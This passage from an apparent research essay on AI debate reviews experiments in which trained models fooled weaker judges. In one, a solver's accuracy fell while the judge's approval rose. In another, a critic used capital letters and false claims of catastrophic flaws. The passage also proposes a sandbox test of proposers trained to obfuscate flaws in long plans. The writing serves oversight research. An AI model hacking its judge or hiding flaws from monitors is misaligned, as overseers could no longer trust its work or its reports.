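Arcadia Alignment also had the critic write 50 critiques of each solution and chose the most damaging one. This made no clear difference to accuracy, because one ordinary critique was already enough on most problems. If the flaws had been obfuscated, an ordinary critique would probably have failed, so the experiment suggests that selection against a weak judge doesn't automatically produce diffuse flaws, at least in short solutions with little selection. The experiment used so few problems that it could easily have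 missed a rare effect.

The critics had no private space to think, which created a small version of the gap between detecting a flaw and locating it. A critic would assert several flaws, find that they weren't flaws, and only then reach a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to distrust it. A rival that detects signs of a flaw in a long plan but has to search for it in public could lose credibility in the same way.

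In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind trained models instead of selecting among their answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. In their experiments on competition mathematics, one model, Alice, solved a problem and another, Bob, attacked the solution. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob.

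Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Alice had learned to fool the judge. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed level. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. For example, if training on the verdicts had peaked at 60% accuracy and training on the true answers at 80%, debate would have reached 69%.

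Bob's task was to attack every solution, right or wrong, so training rewarded him for unfounded warnings that convinced the judge. He did point out real mistakes, but he also used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early experiments without a limit on the length of Bob's visible statements, he learned to fool the judge, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to impose a limit to get their results. They acknowledge that the limit might also stop Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. A diffuse flaw would be especially hard to explain in a short statement.

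According to Carro and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a weaker judge has also raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning in other work, where the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Judge hacking therefore seems common in debate training. But a capable critic can usually read the whole solution to a competition problem, which leaves little room for obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to use debate for agents whose work runs to millions of tokens, but their experiments don't reach that length.

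### How common is obfuscation?

These experiments may have produced no obfuscated arguments because such arguments are rare, or because the tasks were too short. Geoffrey Irving argued for the second explanation in 2025, in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. He wrote that experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that as a result researchers had done too little detailed empirical work on it. He hoped to build new datasets to probe for obfuscated arguments.

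Beth Barnes agreed. She explained that showing debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many examples, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. She preferred a standard under which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and must be right almost every time.

Standard calculations support her point. An experiment needs about 800 debates to have an 80% chance of telling a judge who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing. It needs only about 20 to tell one who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and a team could spend days on each of those 20. The 2026 experiments mostly used hundreds of short problems or hundreds of people reading a page or two each, so Irving's criticism still applies to them.

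But Barnes was less sure that the problem is widespread than Irving's remark might suggest. In 2025 she thought it plausible that, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised, the recipe in Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post doesn't work. If a capable model usually has some idea which half of an argument is weaker, the rival can use those hints to find the flaw.

Jacob Pfau was optimistic for a more practical reason. Current models already carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to vaguer ones, and he expected that to continue. He thought the value of debate would then depend on the resources needed to make this transfer more reliable. That could make obfuscation a less urgent problem, but it doesn't show that a model trained to defend long plans would avoid it.

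The results on failure records support neither side strongly. They show that a model can be unable to locate the fault in long work even with the knowledge that the work failed, which is one condition for an obfuscated argument. But human experts found a decisive step in those records, usually in under an hour. The models therefore struggled at least partly because they lacked skill, and better models may overcome this.

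### A test on plans

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using long plans with known outcomes. Software plans would suit because researchers can run them in a sandbox, an isolated test system. The proposer could write plans of 8 to 128 steps for moving an invented hospital's database. Researchers would run every plan repeatedly, but the rival and the judge could not. The rival would instead have the results of thousands of earlier plans, which would give it general grounds for expecting a plan to fail.

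The experiment would need four groups of plans:

- failing plans from an untrained proposer, whose flaws are accidental;
- failing plans from a proposer trained to get past the rival and the judge;
- sound plans of the same lengths;
- plans with a flaw that is certainly obfuscated.

The last group checks whether the experiment could detect the problem. For example, the researchers could adapt the RSA-2048 case so that each of 64 steps works only if a certain range contains no factor of a huge number. They would know which step fails because they chose the factors. If their measurements didn't show a wide gap between detecting a flaw and locating it here, they could learn nothing from the other groups.

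For each plan, the rival would first estimate the probability of failure, then name a step or pair of steps and propose a repair. The researchers would make the repair and run the plan again. This is the same test as in Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error, but with an actual run instead of an expert's opinion. Allowing pairs would cover clashes like the one between steps 12 and 50. The researchers would separately count plans that no small repair rescued, since those failures probably came from many small risks.

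If obfuscation is common, the rival should still detect most failures in the trained proposer's 64-step plans, but its repairs should work little more often than random ones. Giving it ten times more computing time should hardly help. The gap between detection and repair should be much smaller for the untrained proposer's plans. If obfuscation is rare, the rival should locate flaws about as well as it detects them, or training should produce few plans whose flaws it can detect but not locate.

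A hundred failing plans of each kind would be enough to show a large difference. If the rival located 60% of the accidental flaws and 20% of the others, the gap of 40 percentage points would have a standard error of only about 6 points. Human judges could then spend several hours on each of about 20 debates, as Barnes recommended, with at least half the debates about sound plans. The honest proposer should be free to add checkpoints or independent evidence to those plans, because obfuscation does less harm if sound plans usually have a stronger defence.

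The researchers would also need to know whether the proposer had hidden the flaw from its rival. They could show a copy of the proposer the original's private reasoning and ask it to find the flaw. If the copy could find it, the flaw was hidden rather than obfuscated.

A negative result would be hard to interpret if the training had been too weak. Arcadia Alignment treats rising approval from the judge together with falling accuracy as a sign of enough selection. The same sign would work here, so the researchers should keep training until the proposer wins more often with worse plans, then test whether the rival can still find the faults.

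Even then, a sandbox has no late suppliers or tired staff, and in a real migration the steps that depend on them may be the ones nobody can check in advance. Finding obfuscated plans in the sandbox would therefore be a strong warning about real ones, but finding none would be weaker evidence that real plans are sound.
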